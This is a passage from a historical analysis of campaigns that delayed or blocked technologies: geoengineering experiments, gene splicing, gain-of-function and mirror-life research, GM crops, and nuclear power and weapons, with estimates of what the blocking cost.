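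SCoPEx formally continued for three more years. In June 2021 more than 30 Indigenous organisations asked Harvard to end it, and Greta Thunberg and Naomi Klein spoke against it at an online meeting. Shaw and Stock's *An Update on SCoPEx* reports that the team told the committee in August 2023 that it had suspended work. Harvard announced the end of the project on 18 March 2024. The Indigenous Environmental Network's *Indigenous Peoples Celebrate End of Harvard's Geoengineering Experiment SCoPEx* (2024) credits "years of sustained resistance".

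The researchers gave different reasons. Keutsch told reporters that it was time to focus on other research, according to *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down* in Scientific American. Keith, who had moved to the University of Chicago in 2023, told Frumkin and Peng that critical news coverage and pressure from activists had made it harder to proceed (*Controversial Harvard Geoengineering Project Abandoned After Advisory Committee Report*).

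The public consultation the committee had asked for never took place. In Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* (2024), a former chair recalls that the committee and the scientists struggled to agree on who should run it. The campaign had therefore led first to a summer's postponement and then to a requirement that nobody managed to meet. Harvard kept its solar geoengineering programme and planned to use the balloon platform for unrelated research on the stratosphere.

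### Geoengineering after SCoPEx

Keith concluded that next time "we won't be open in the same way." The former committee chair worried that other scientists would reach the same conclusion, and one team already seemed to have done so. In April 2024, with little public notice, researchers from the University of Washington began spraying sea salt from the deck of the *Hornet*, a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California, to study how salt particles might brighten clouds. The city ordered them to stop in May, and the council voted in June not to let them resume, although the city's consultants had found no health hazard. Legal Planet attributes the decision partly to the lack of open consultation.

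People with less to lose have gone ahead with their own launches. In 2022 an American start-up, Make Sunsets, released balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico. The Mexican government announced a ban, and the company stopped its work there but launched more balloons in the United States. Harrison also describes an independent researcher in Britain who made unannounced flights in October 2021 and September 2022, using hardware that cost less than $1,000. Make Sunsets released under 10 grams of sulphur per flight, and the British researcher did not try to measure any effect on the atmosphere, so these launches did little to replace the measurements Keutsch had planned.

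Climate scientists and activists delayed outdoor geoengineering experiments, but research on paper and on computers grew quickly, so AI Impacts goes too far in saying that they "effectively prevented" research. By AI Impacts' own account, the number of papers on geoengineering rose more than twentyfold within two years after the editor of a major climate journal broke a taboo on the subject. AI Impacts is probably right, though, that scientists' reluctance made the activists' work easier. Only a minority of climate scientists supported the research, so a university that cancelled an experiment faced few complaints from inside the profession.

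Campaigners helped prevent outdoor geoengineering experiments in Britain for over a decade, but public funding has since returned. In May 2025 the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds speculative science, announced a programme worth about £57 million, far larger than SPICE, that included several small outdoor tests. In one, a Cambridge team planned to expose mineral dust to the stratosphere on a balloon and bring it back without releasing any.

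In the United States, the most energetic opponents are now on the political right. Tennessee banned geoengineering in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Some supporters of these laws believe in "chemtrails", the conspiracy theory that aircraft are secretly spraying the public with chemicals. The laws are legal bans rather than funding limits, but none of the three states was a centre for this research. *How a conspiracy-fueled campaign could turn Republicans against weather modification* (Hiar, 2026) describes a group called The GeoFight that uses lawsuits, donations and social media to spread the cause.

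The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* (2026) argues against state and federal bans on research. In November the federation welcomed a change in Alaska, where people were turning from a ban towards permits with close oversight, according to *Climate Permitting Works* (2026).

Environmentalists are less united on solar geoengineering than they were in 2021. Some mainstream groups now openly call for more research, as Hiar (2026) reports in *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting*. The field has also attracted investors. Stardust, an Israeli-American company, raised $60 million in 2025 from backers who are betting that governments will eventually pay for its technology. Lazard (2026) warns in *Planetary Power* that states and companies increasingly approach the field as a contest for strategic advantage. In November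 2026, researchers, advocates and funders met privately in Iceland, as described in Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026).

Neither form of pressure that stopped SPICE and SCoPEx would work well on Stardust. The company does not need a research council's approval to spend its investors' money, and it has no consumers who could boycott it. But it needs governments as customers, so campaigners may have more success persuading them not to buy than stopping the research.

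### The gene-splicing pause and the Cambridge council

In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford and ten other scientists asked colleagues to put off only two kinds of gene-splicing experiment. One could give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other involved genes from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer. Berg had already postponed his own experiment in 1971 after other biologists objected.

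The pause lasted seven months, until the Asilomar meeting, and nobody is known to have broken it. Few laboratories could do the work then, and their leaders mostly knew one another. They also expected to start again soon, so they lost little by waiting. At Asilomar they limited the discussion to accidents and how to contain them, leaving aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings. A few lawyers and many journalists attended, but nobody represented the people who lived near the laboratories.

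Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, got involved the following year, when Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for experiments at the second-highest of four safety levels. Some of Harvard's scientists opposed the plan, including the biologist Ruth Hubbard and her husband George Wald, a Nobel laureate. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had quarrelled with Harvard for years and readily took up their cause. After two crowded hearings, the city council voted on 7 July 1976 to halt work at the two highest levels for three months, and it later extended the halt.

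The council also appointed a review board of residents, none of whom worked in the field. They included a nurse who was also a nun, an engineer, and a former mayor who ran a heating-oil business. The board spent about 100 hours on the matter, much of it questioning scientists from both sides. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended allowing the research with extra safeguards, and the council passed its ordinance in February.

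The board found no hazard that the scientists had missed and accepted most of the federal guidelines, but it added practical checks. Laboratories had to put a community representative on their safety committees, test their bacteria for resistance to antibiotics, and watch for signs that the organisms were surviving in workers' bodies. The board also wanted Harvard's planned experiments to use more heavily weakened bacteria than the federal rules required.

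The larger change was that the city's rules, unlike the federal guidelines, bound companies as well as grant holders. The local committee also gave residents a continuing say in work that only scientists had supervised until then.

Higher-risk experiments in Cambridge stopped for seven months, but simpler gene splicing continued there. Scientists in most other places followed only the federal guidelines. Several other towns held similar debates, and nearly all let the work proceed. Many biotechnology companies later set up in Cambridge, and some of their executives said clear local rules made it easier to invest. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would probably have attracted them anyway, but the ordinance evidently did not drive them away.

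The federal guidelines affected the race to make bacteria produce human insulin more than the city's rules did. In 1978 they required the highest level of containment for work with the human gene, so a Harvard team under Walter Gilbert flew to Porton Down, a British military laboratory, to use its facilities. Genentech, a young Californian company, instead built the gene from chemicals, which the guidelines did not restrict in the same way, and won the race.

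### Gain-of-function research before the pandemic

The first pause in gain-of-function experiments also came from the scientists themselves. In January 2012, after a public outcry over two studies of bird flu, leading influenza researchers agreed to stop similar work for 60 days, but resumed it only after about a year.

In the summer of 2014, several safety lapses at American government laboratories came to light. Dozens of workers at the Centers for Disease Control may have been exposed to live anthrax, the agency revealed that it had sent out a contaminated flu sample, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. On 14 July the Cambridge Working Group, a group of scientists who met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a halt to experiments that could create pandemic viruses until the risks and benefits had been credibly studied. Hundreds of others signed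 their statement. A rival group, Scientists for Science, replied that such research was valuable and that existing safeguards were adequate.

In October 2014 the Obama administration paused new federal funding for certain experiments on influenza and two coronaviruses, SARS and MERS. It asked scientists who already had funding, from any source, to stop voluntarily. The pause affected about 20 projects, but the NIH later exempted roughly half of them, partly because some of the work was useful for developing vaccines and treatments. In December 2017, under the first Trump administration, the NIH lifted the pause and the health department introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals. Only a handful of projects then went to the reviewers.

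The Cambridge Working Group has a fairly good claim to have shaped this policy. Its members asked for a pause followed by a study of risks and benefits, and the White House ordered exactly that three months later. But officials cited the accidents when they announced the pause, and many of the same scientists had made the same arguments since 2012 without getting one from the government. The accidents, the kind of outside shock that Sabatier thought coalitions need, gave officials a reason to act at once, and the scientists had a proposal ready.

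The group stopped about ten projects for up to three years by targeting their public funding. Most of its members wanted to permanently change which experiments scientists carry out, but they got a review process that was rarely used.

### The campaigns after COVID-19

During the pandemic, the suspicion that the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, the Chinese city where the first known cases appeared, made gain-of-function research a national issue and drew people into the debate who had never heard of the 2014 argument. Investigators still disagree about whether the virus escaped from a laboratory or spread to humans from animals.

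White Coat Waste Project was among the first groups to exploit it. Anthony Bellotti, a former Republican strategist, founded the organisation to oppose taxpayer-funded animal experiments. In April 2020 it publicised that some NIH money had reached the Wuhan Institute of Virology through EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit. President Trump promised to end the grant, and the NIH cancelled it a week later. The group kept using public records to find other grants and told sympathetic journalists and members of Congress about them.

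White Coat Waste mainly objects to public funding of animal experiments, so a funding limit largely satisfies it. Some scientists who feared another pandemic wanted more, and in 2023 they founded Biosafety Now to campaign for independent regulation of dangerous pathogen research. The two groups could work for the same restriction without agreeing on its purpose, just as bishops and sellers of adult stem-cell treatments could both oppose embryo research.

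In 2023, Florida banned research that makes potential pandemic pathogens more dangerous. The Biden administration chose stricter review instead, and in May 2024 it published a new policy due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before that date, President Trump signed an order against dangerous gain-of-function research and told officials to replace the policy. That summer, the NIH identified about 40 projects for possible suspension, including studies of tuberculosis that many scientists considered safe.

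Trump's order had set a 120-day deadline for the replacement policy, but it took more than a year. The *U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, published in July 2026, shifted the government from reviewing the riskiest work towards refusing to fund it.

Campaigners, the pandemic and party politics all contributed to this, and the order of events helps to separate their effects. Before 2020 the parties did not differ much, and voters paid little attention when a Democratic administration started the pause and a Republican one ended it. COVID-19 divided the parties, as Republicans took up the theory that the virus came from a laboratory much more readily than Democrats did. This was partly because the theory reflected badly on China and on Anthony Fauci, the government scientist whose institute had funded the EcoHealth grant.

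However, the pandemic alone cannot explain why the funding ended when it did. Suspicion about Wuhan was already widespread in 2021, but for the next four years the federal government only tightened its rules. It ended the funding within four months of Trump taking office in 2025. If he had lost the election, Biden's policy would probably have taken effect, and laboratories would have faced more reviews but could have kept much of the work.

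Campaigners probably influenced that outcome less than either the pandemic or the election did. The president already blamed a laboratory for COVID-19 and did not need much persuading. But campaigners kept the subject in the news after most voters had moved on, and pointed politicians to specific grants they could attack. By then they also had allies in office, including the NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, who had been a prominent critic of Fauci during the pandemic.

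A limit on federal funding also misses research paid for in other ways. In 2022 scientists at Boston University tested a laboratory-made version of the COVID-19 virus on mice. The university said it had not needed federal approval because it had paid for the experiment itself, though the NIH questioned this. Federal reviewers had not considered the experiment, but Boston's public health commission, which had the power to refuse it, had approved it. Few other American cities have such a body.

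### Mirror life

Scientists called for a stop to mirror life before anyone had made it. Many of the molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms, which differ like left and right gloves. A bacterium made from the opposite forms might have few natural predators and escape much of the immune system, which works partly by recognising shapes.

In December 2024, a group of 38 researchers warned in *Science* that a mirror bacterium, built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules, could cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants, and might be impossible to remove from the environment once it spread. They thought that building one would take at least ten years. They asked scientists not to attempt it, and funders not to pay for attempts, unless strong evidence emerged that mirror life would be safe. Their proposal did not cover work on mirror-image molecules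 alone, which cannot reproduce and might be useful as longer-lasting medicines.

Some of the signatories had been working towards mirror cells themselves. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, had a grant for this work but dropped the goal after discussing the danger with colleagues. Because she and others like her were giving up their own research, their warning had a credibility that outside campaigners would have struggled to match.

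Others took up the cause quickly. Participants discussed it at the 50th-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, and scientists held further conferences in Paris and Manchester that year. A UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium. The American policy of July 2026 ruled out federal funding for the work, about 19 months after the first warning.

No accident had prompted this. The research was at an early stage, when restraint is in theory easiest, and no companies, patients or armies were waiting for the results. Scientists who wanted to understand how life began could study ordinary artificial cells instead. Unlike the 1974 halt, the proposed one had no planned end, but it required scientists to give up even less because nobody was close to success.

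The disagreement over research that stops short of a complete cell is harder to settle. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in Hangzhou makes mirror-image versions of biological machinery, has argued against stopping research on the molecules. Some of that machinery would be useful for making drugs but would also bring a mirror bacterium closer. Strict limits would block some medical research, while loose ones might leave little work for the first person who chose to ignore the warning. The American policy does not bind Chinese laboratories or private American ones, so for now restraint there depends on scientists continuing to agree that nobody should make a mirror bacterium.

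## Case histories of blocked industries: genetically modified crops and nuclear technology

Few people defend a balloon test or a bacterium that has not been built, but large seed companies backed genetically modified (GM) crops, electricity utilities backed nuclear power, and the armed forces of two superpowers backed nuclear weapons. Campaigners still kept GM crops out of most of Europe's fields and helped to close Germany's reactors. Elsewhere they often failed, even with the same arguments and tactics.

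### The first field release

In 1983 Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, plant scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, planned to spray potatoes with bacteria they had altered. The ordinary strain makes a protein that helps ice form on leaves. Lindow and Panopoulos had deleted the gene for this protein, hoping the altered bacteria would displace the ordinary ones and protect the crop from light frosts. The NIH approved the experiment, which would have been the first authorised outdoor release of a genetically engineered organism. Jeremy Rifkin, the activist behind that year's letter from Christian leaders, then sued the government through his Foundation on Economic Trends.

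American law requires federal agencies to examine the environmental effects of major decisions before making them, so Rifkin did not have to prove that the bacteria were dangerous. On 16 May 1984 a judge halted the experiment because the NIH had started approving such releases without that review, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's case summary, *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1984). The Reporter also records that in February 1985 an appeals court agreed that the NIH's assessment was inadequate but let the agency go on considering other releases.

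Advanced Genetic Sciences, a Californian firm that did not need NIH money, got a permit for similar bacteria from the Environmental Protection Agency instead. Rifkin's group challenged that too, but a court upheld the permit ruling in March 1986, as ELR's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986) reports. Local opponents had more success when Monterey County, where the firm planned its test, forbade it. The agency suspended the permit after learning that the firm had already injected the bacteria into trees on its roof.

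The firm sprayed strawberries in another county in April 1987, and Lindow treated his potatoes a few days later. The delay was about three and a half years, and Rifkin's lawsuits caused only part of it. The lawsuits did not hold back the industry for long, since American farmers were planting GM crops on a large scale by 1996.

### From European supermarkets to governments

Two British supermarket chains, Sainsbury's and Safeway, began selling purée made from GM tomatoes in 1996. It was clearly labelled and cheaper than the ordinary kind, and it sold well. Both chains withdrew it within about three years.

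In March 1996 the British government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people, after years of assuring them that beef was safe. This made official assurances about food much harder to believe, though the disease had nothing to do with genetic engineering. That autumn, GM soya arrived from America mixed with ordinary soya, so shoppers could not tell which foods contained the GM kind. The cloning of Dolly the sheep became news in February 1997.

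Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth, consumer organisations, farmers and religious groups campaigned throughout this period, and newspapers took up the phrase "Frankenstein food". Between 1996 and 1999 opposition to GM food rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France, from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece and from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain. The polls don't show how much of the rise was due to the campaign and how much to the food scare, because the two overlapped.

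Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, removed GM ingredients from its own-brand products in 1998, and the other large chains had followed by spring 1999. This fits Baron and Diermeier's model of private politics well. A supermarket has a reputation to protect and can replace one kind of soya with another at little cost. Shoppers had no reason to object to the change, because the early GM crops mainly helped farmers control weeds and insects. Monsanto, the leading GM seed company, spent about $5 million on a single European advertising campaign in 1998, but ignoring customers would have hurt the retailers more than ignoring Monsanto.

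Some governments also banned GM crops that the European Union had already approved, and Green parties had joined coalitions in several countries. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. The EU never passed a law declaring a moratorium, but it approved no new GM crop or food between October 1998 and May 2004.

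European law helped the campaigners because each GM crop needed approval, and a minority of governments could keep it off the market by refusing to vote for it.

The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the delay had broken trade rules. By then approvals had resumed, but few farmers benefited because many governments still banned cultivation. In 2018 European farmers grew GM crops on roughly 100,000 hectares, nearly all of it in Spain, compared with more than 70 million hectares in the United States. Europe kept importing large quantities of GM soya for animal feed, since meat from animals that ate it needs no label.

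The campaign was mainly against planting and eating GM crops, but it affected research too. A company has little reason to spend ten years developing a seed that its nearest customers can't plant. European scientists and companies applied to run far fewer field trials after 1998. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina, citing a lack of acceptance in Europe.

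### Why the campaign achieved less in the United States

American opponents used many of the same arguments but started from a worse position. In 1992 the Food and Drug Administration decided to treat most GM foods like any others, without special approval or labels. By 1999 about half of American soya was genetically modified, and the farmers who grew it had become a lobby for the technology. The country had not had a food scandal like mad cow disease, and no Green party held seats in government.

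Without labels, shoppers could not easily boycott GM food, so campaigners tried to make labels compulsory. In 2012 Californians rejected a labelling proposal by 51 to 49 per cent, after food and seed companies spent about $46 million opposing it. Vermont passed a labelling law in 2014, but Congress replaced it two years later with a weaker national one.

The campaign stopped particular crops when a few buyers could refuse them. Monsanto stopped selling an insect-resistant potato in 2001, after McDonald's and other large buyers had told suppliers not to use it. In 2004 it shelved a herbicide-tolerant wheat, which many North American farmers had turned against because they feared losing sales to Europe and Japan. European campaigners had therefore helped to block a crop in North America without winning a vote there.

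### Golden Rice in the Philippine courts

Golden Rice is genetically modified to produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency can blind or kill young children. Public institutes developed the Philippine version for poor consumers, so the usual complaint about corporate profits applied to it less than to most GM crops. Greenpeace and Masipag, a Filipino network of farmers and scientists, still led determined opposition to it.

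Their main tool was the writ of kalikasan, named after the Filipino word for nature. It lets people ask a court to protect their constitutional right to a healthy environment. The groups first used it in 2012 against trials of insect-resistant (Bt) eggplant. The Philippine Court of Appeals (2024) recounts the case in its judgment on Golden Rice. It had ordered the trials to stop in 2013, and in December 2015 the Supreme Court agreed, struck down the national rules on GM crops and froze new applications. Seven months later the Supreme Court set aside its decision because the trials had ended before the 2013 order. The lawsuit therefore stopped none of the trials, although the government had meanwhile written new rules that gave the public more say.

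The second lawsuit had a larger effect, blocking both Golden Rice and Bt eggplant. The Philippine Rice Research Institute (PhilRice) applied in February 2017 to field-test Golden Rice and received a permit in May 2019. By 2021 the rice was also approved for eating and planting. Masipag, Greenpeace and others petitioned the Supreme Court in October 2022, and on 17 April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permits for both crops. The order stopped commercial planting and field testing until the developers had dealt with the safety, health and legal issues, according to the Philippine News Agency's *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant*.

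The court cited a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the crops' effects, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper. Few new crops could meet that standard. Food regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States had already found Golden Rice safe to eat, according to ISAAA's *PhilRice Calls for Reversal of Court Decision on Golden Rice*. ISAAA promotes agricultural biotechnology, but the approvals are a matter of record. They do not fully address the court's concerns, which also included the environment where Filipino farmers would grow the rice.

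In August 2024 the court modified its ruling but kept the ban on both crops, and PhilRice appealed to the Supreme Court. The appeal was still undecided in December 2025, when the Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025) reported that even government projects to support the crops had stopped. The Supreme Court does not appear to have issued a final ruling since.

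The same campaigners have hardly slowed GM corn, which Philippine farmers have planted since 2003. It covered 741,000 hectares by February 2025, and an earlier count of 709,000 hectares was about 85 per cent of the country's corn area, according to the Inquirer's *Legal obstacles hamper adoption of genetically modified crops*. Corn growers would lose money immediately if a court banned their seed, while no lobby represents the children who might benefit from Golden Rice.

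Another publicly developed GM rice, with extra iron and zinc, was approved for planting in April 2026. Masipag wants the government to suspend the approval, and argues that higher wages and lower food prices would address malnutrition better than "techno-fixes" (Davao Today, *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice*, 2026). The industry has meanwhile been reaching out to judges. ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) describes a two-day event for members of the judiciary, including representatives of the Supreme Court and the Court of Appeals. ISAAA organised it with CropLife Philippines, a trade association for seed and pesticide companies, and took the participants to a seed plant.

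### Europe's rules on gene editing

Gene editing can make small changes to a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species. Many European scientists hoped it would be exempt from the rules for older GM crops. A French small farmers' union and several environmental groups went to court to prevent this, and in 2018 the EU's highest court agreed that the rules applied. The European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency's *Council Adopts Regulation on New Genomic Techniques* (2026) identifies that ruling as the background to the reform the EU has now passed.

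The European Parliament approved the new regulation on 17 June 2026 without amending the text that national governments had agreed. It came into force on 16 July, but most of it will apply only after a two-year implementation period (Brunton, 2026, *EU approves New Genomic Techniques for plants*). Plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced will count as conventional once officials have checked them. Plants with larger changes will still need a risk assessment and authorisation (European Parliament, 2026, *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture*).

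Opponents failed to stop the easier route for gene-edited plants, but they kept some earlier restrictions. Parliament insisted that the route exclude plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides, the traits that dominated the first GM crops. Organic farmers can't use gene-edited plants, and national governments may still ban cultivation of the more heavily modified ones, according to ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture*. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti add in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* that the EU still has no equivalent route for edited farm animals or microorganisms.

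Inf'OGM, a French organisation critical of GM crops, describes the reform as the deregulation of most new GM plants and says it passed "despite fierce opposition". The opponents had held out for eight years after winning in court. They then faced farmers' organisations that wanted the new seeds. Such organisations had not been a strong force against them in the 1990s.

### Reactors in the United States

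The best-known American protest against nuclear power took place at Seabrook, New Hampshire, where police arrested more than 1,400 people for occupying a construction site in May 1977. The occupation lasted about a day, and construction continued. The protest inspired similar groups elsewhere, but opponents did more to delay reactors through hearings, courts and local governments.

Each reactor needed a construction permit and then an operating licence, and local groups could contest both. Their challenges almost never led regulators to refuse a licence. But a utility that had borrowed billions of dollars paid interest while it waited, so opponents could hurt it financially by causing delays, even if they lost the case.

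The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down in March 1979, strengthened the position of opponents of nuclear power. Regulators began to require plans for evacuating the area around a plant, and these normally relied on local officials. In 1983 Suffolk County, on Long Island, decided that a safe evacuation was impossible and refused to help plan one. The owners of the nearby Shoreham plant had spent more than $5 billion on it, but they eventually agreed to close it before it had run commercially. Massachusetts also refused to plan for an accident at Seabrook, just across its border. The first Seabrook reactor opened in 1990, but by then its main owner had gone bankrupt and abandoned the second.

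These victories do not explain why American utilities stopped ordering reactors, because orders had collapsed before the accident. Growth in electricity use fell from about 7 per cent a year to less than half that after the 1973 oil crisis, and utilities found that they had planned far too many power stations. They cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973, along with dozens of coal plants, which had attracted much less protest. High interest rates also made any large project harder to finance.

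Protest may have had more effect by raising construction costs. AI Impacts says that safety oversight made American nuclear plants ten times as expensive to build, and links the regulations to public opposition. This probably overstates the effect of regulation. In a 2020 study, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, contributed more than half of the increase in construction costs between 1976 and 1987. Some of that supervision was meant to satisfy regulators, but some reflected poor management.

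Whatever the cause, the rise in costs was self-reinforcing. Until about 1970, reactors had been getting cheaper as companies built more of them. Blocking the use of the technology therefore slowed its development, because companies built fewer reactors and so, as AI Impacts also argues, had fewer chances to test designs and learn to build them cheaply and safely.

### Germany's exit

A site occupation worked better at Wyhl, a village in south-west Germany. In February 1975 local people occupied the site of a planned reactor. Police cleared it, but within days thousands of demonstrators retook it and stayed for months. Many of the opponents were winegrowers who feared that steam from the cooling towers would harm their grapes. They were also conservative voters in a state with a conservative government, which made them hard to dismiss as radicals. A court interrupted the work, and although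 later rulings favoured the builders, the reactor was never built.

Protesters could not repeat this everywhere. At Brokdorf, near Hamburg, they drew much larger crowds and won a long court-ordered halt, but the plant opened in 1986.

| Plant | What opponents did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wyhl, Germany | Occupied the site and sued | Never built |
| Brokdorf, Germany | Held mass demonstrations and sued | Opened in 1986, closed in 2021 |
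| Seabrook, New Hampshire | Occupied the site, contested licences, refused to plan an evacuation | One of two reactors opened, in 1990 |
| Shoreham, New York | Refused to plan an evacuation | Finished, but never ran commercially |
| Diablo Canyon, California | Blockaded the site and contested licences | Opened in 1985 and still running |
| Rancho Seco, California | Won a local referendum | Closed in 1989 after 14 years |

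The German movement's great advantage was an electoral system that gave seats to small parties. The Greens entered the federal parliament in 1983 with under 6 per cent of the vote, which would have won them no seats in the United States. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, the much larger Social Democratic Party turned against nuclear power too. The two parties formed a government in 1998 and agreed with the utilities to limit the life of existing reactors.

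Chancellor Angela Merkel's centre-right government extended those limits in 2010. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan, and she shut Germany's oldest reactors within days. Later that month the Greens won the election in Baden-Württemberg, a conservative stronghold that includes Wyhl. Parliament then voted to close all the reactors by the end of 2022. The last three ran until April 2023 because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

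Fukushima explains the timing of Merkel's reversal but not the reason for it, since Britain and France kept their reactors after the same disaster. Much as Sabatier's framework would predict, the reversal came in a country where campaigners had spent 35 years building a party, a body of sympathetic experts and a public majority.

Germany's anti-nuclear campaign got working plants closed earlier than cost alone probably would have. It had less to do with the end of construction, since utilities ordered their last reactors in the early 1980s, before Chernobyl, when demand was growing slowly and they already had plenty of capacity.

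Germany has kept to its decision, but several other governments have changed course. Sweden, whose voters backed a phase-out in 1980, dropped its ban on new reactors in 2010. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025. California voted in 2022 to keep Diablo Canyon open for another five years, although its owner had agreed with environmental groups to close it. In 2024 the owner of Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor, which had closed for economic reasons in 2019, announced plans to restart it and sell the power to Microsoft. Rising demand for electricity and the need for low-carbon sources have weakened the case for closure. But a plant is much harder to reopen once its owner has begun to dismantle it, so a campaign that closes one may have a lasting effect even if public opinion changes.

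### Nuclear weapons

Campaigners have had some effect on nuclear weapons despite military competition. The best evidence comes from Kazakhstan, then part of the Soviet Union, where the army had tested hundreds of weapons near the city of Semipalatinsk.

In February 1989 radioactive gas leaked from underground tests at Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet nuclear test site, in Kazakhstan. The poet Olzhas Suleimenov, who was running for the Soviet parliament, called for a public meeting on television, and thousands came. They founded the Nevada-Semipalatinsk movement, named after the main American and Soviet test sites. Harrison credits its protests with forcing the authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 tests scheduled for that year. The number is plausible, since the army carried out the other seven, three of them before the movement existed. Semipalatinsk held no tests after October 1989, and Kazakhstan's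 president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, closed it in August 1991. Harrison notes that he later acknowledged the movement's part in this.

Political conditions were unusually favourable for the movement. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had already halted testing from 1985 to 1987 and was letting citizens criticise the government more freely. Ten years earlier, Suleimenov would probably have gone to prison for the same campaign. The army moved its next test, in 1990, to an Arctic island, but that was the last Soviet test, which suggests that closing the main site did not simply move the programme elsewhere.

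The American campaign for a "nuclear freeze" was much larger, but its effect is less clear. It asked both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982 perhaps a million people demonstrated in New York, and that November freeze proposals passed in eight of the nine states that voted on them. In May 1983 the Catholic bishops published a letter on nuclear weapons that supported a halt, both because of the danger of nuclear war and because Catholic teaching forbids the deliberate killing of civilians. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution the same month, but it did not bind the president, and the Senate rejected a similar one.

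President Reagan opposed the freeze, went on building weapons and won 49 states in 1984. But he softened his language and began to seek talks, and in 1987 he and Gorbachev agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles. Harrison thinks the campaign contributed to this change. It gave Reagan an electoral reason to look less warlike, though he also had a personal horror of nuclear war, and from 1985 the Soviet leader wanted a deal. The campaign didn't get the freeze it demanded, but it seems to have helped make arms control politically attractive.

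### What the blocking cost

Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha made the best-known estimate of the harm from Germany's nuclear exit. Using hourly data, they compared how power plants ran with how they would probably have run if Germany had not closed reactors after Fukushima. Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power. In their 2019 working paper, they estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year and put the total cost of the exit at about $12 billion a year. Deaths accounted for more than 70 per cent of that cost, which implies a value of nearly $8 million per life. The version published in 2022 gave a lower total cost, €3 billion to €8 billion a year.

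The estimate calculates deaths by multiplying small increases in pollution by a risk taken from other studies, so nobody can identify the people who died. This method is standard, but the estimated cost depends heavily on the assumed risk and on the value placed on a life. The comparison also assumes that wind and solar power would have grown just as much if the reactors had stayed open. Defenders of the exit argue that the two policies were a package, since the coalition that first agreed to close reactors also introduced generous support for renewable energy. If Germany would have built fewer wind farms had it kept its reactors, the exit cost less than estimated.

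The main benefit of Germany's nuclear exit is avoiding a possible accident. Jarvis and colleagues concluded that the risk of one would have to be far greater than experts believe for the exit to be worthwhile. This won't persuade someone who distrusts those experts, as many German campaigners did. Campaigners also bear only part of the responsibility for the extra deaths, because Chancellor Angela Merkel decided on the exit after the Fukushima disaster.

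AI Impacts suggests that these costs provoked so little resistance partly because much of the benefit of keeping or building reactors would have been cleaner air, which no company could charge people for.

The estimates for Golden Rice are weaker. In *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* (2014), the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman calculated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over roughly a decade because of the delay. To estimate the opposition's strength, they reasoned that a rational government would have kept refusing the rice only if it believed approval would cost at least $199 million a year, and they attributed that belief to the opponents' influence.

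Both results assume that the rice was ready in the early 2000s and that only political resistance held it back. The first version, announced in 2000, contained too little beta-carotene to help much. Scientists produced a far richer one in 2005, but the variety that breeders first chose for Asian farmers later gave disappointing yields, so they had to start again with another. The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover therefore argued in 2016 that activists were not the main reason farmers still lacked Golden Rice. Defenders of the rice reply that campaigners helped bring about strict GM regulations, which made this breeding work slower and more expensive. They are probably right, but it is very hard to say how many years this added.

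The benefit of golden rice is uncertain too. Philippine opponents cited an Indian study which found that its beta-carotene broke down quickly in storage. Many children also already receive vitamin A capsules, so the rice would prevent less illness where capsule programmes work well.

The delay since April 2024 is easier to attribute to the campaigners. PhilRice had a finished crop and permission to distribute it, and a court stopped it at their request. AgWeb's *Golden Rice is a Golden Opportunity Worth Fighting For*, an opinion piece on an American farming site, calls the ruling "the equivalent of a death sentence for thousands of kids" but gives no calculation. A proper estimate would require knowing how much of the rice Filipino families would have grown and eaten, and the ban has prevented anyone from finding out.

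## Comparisons across many campaigns

The history of one campaign can show who persuaded whom, but not whether the same tactics would work elsewhere. Comparing campaigns can help. For example, European and American opponents of GM food used much the same arguments, so the arguments alone can't explain why the Europeans achieved more.

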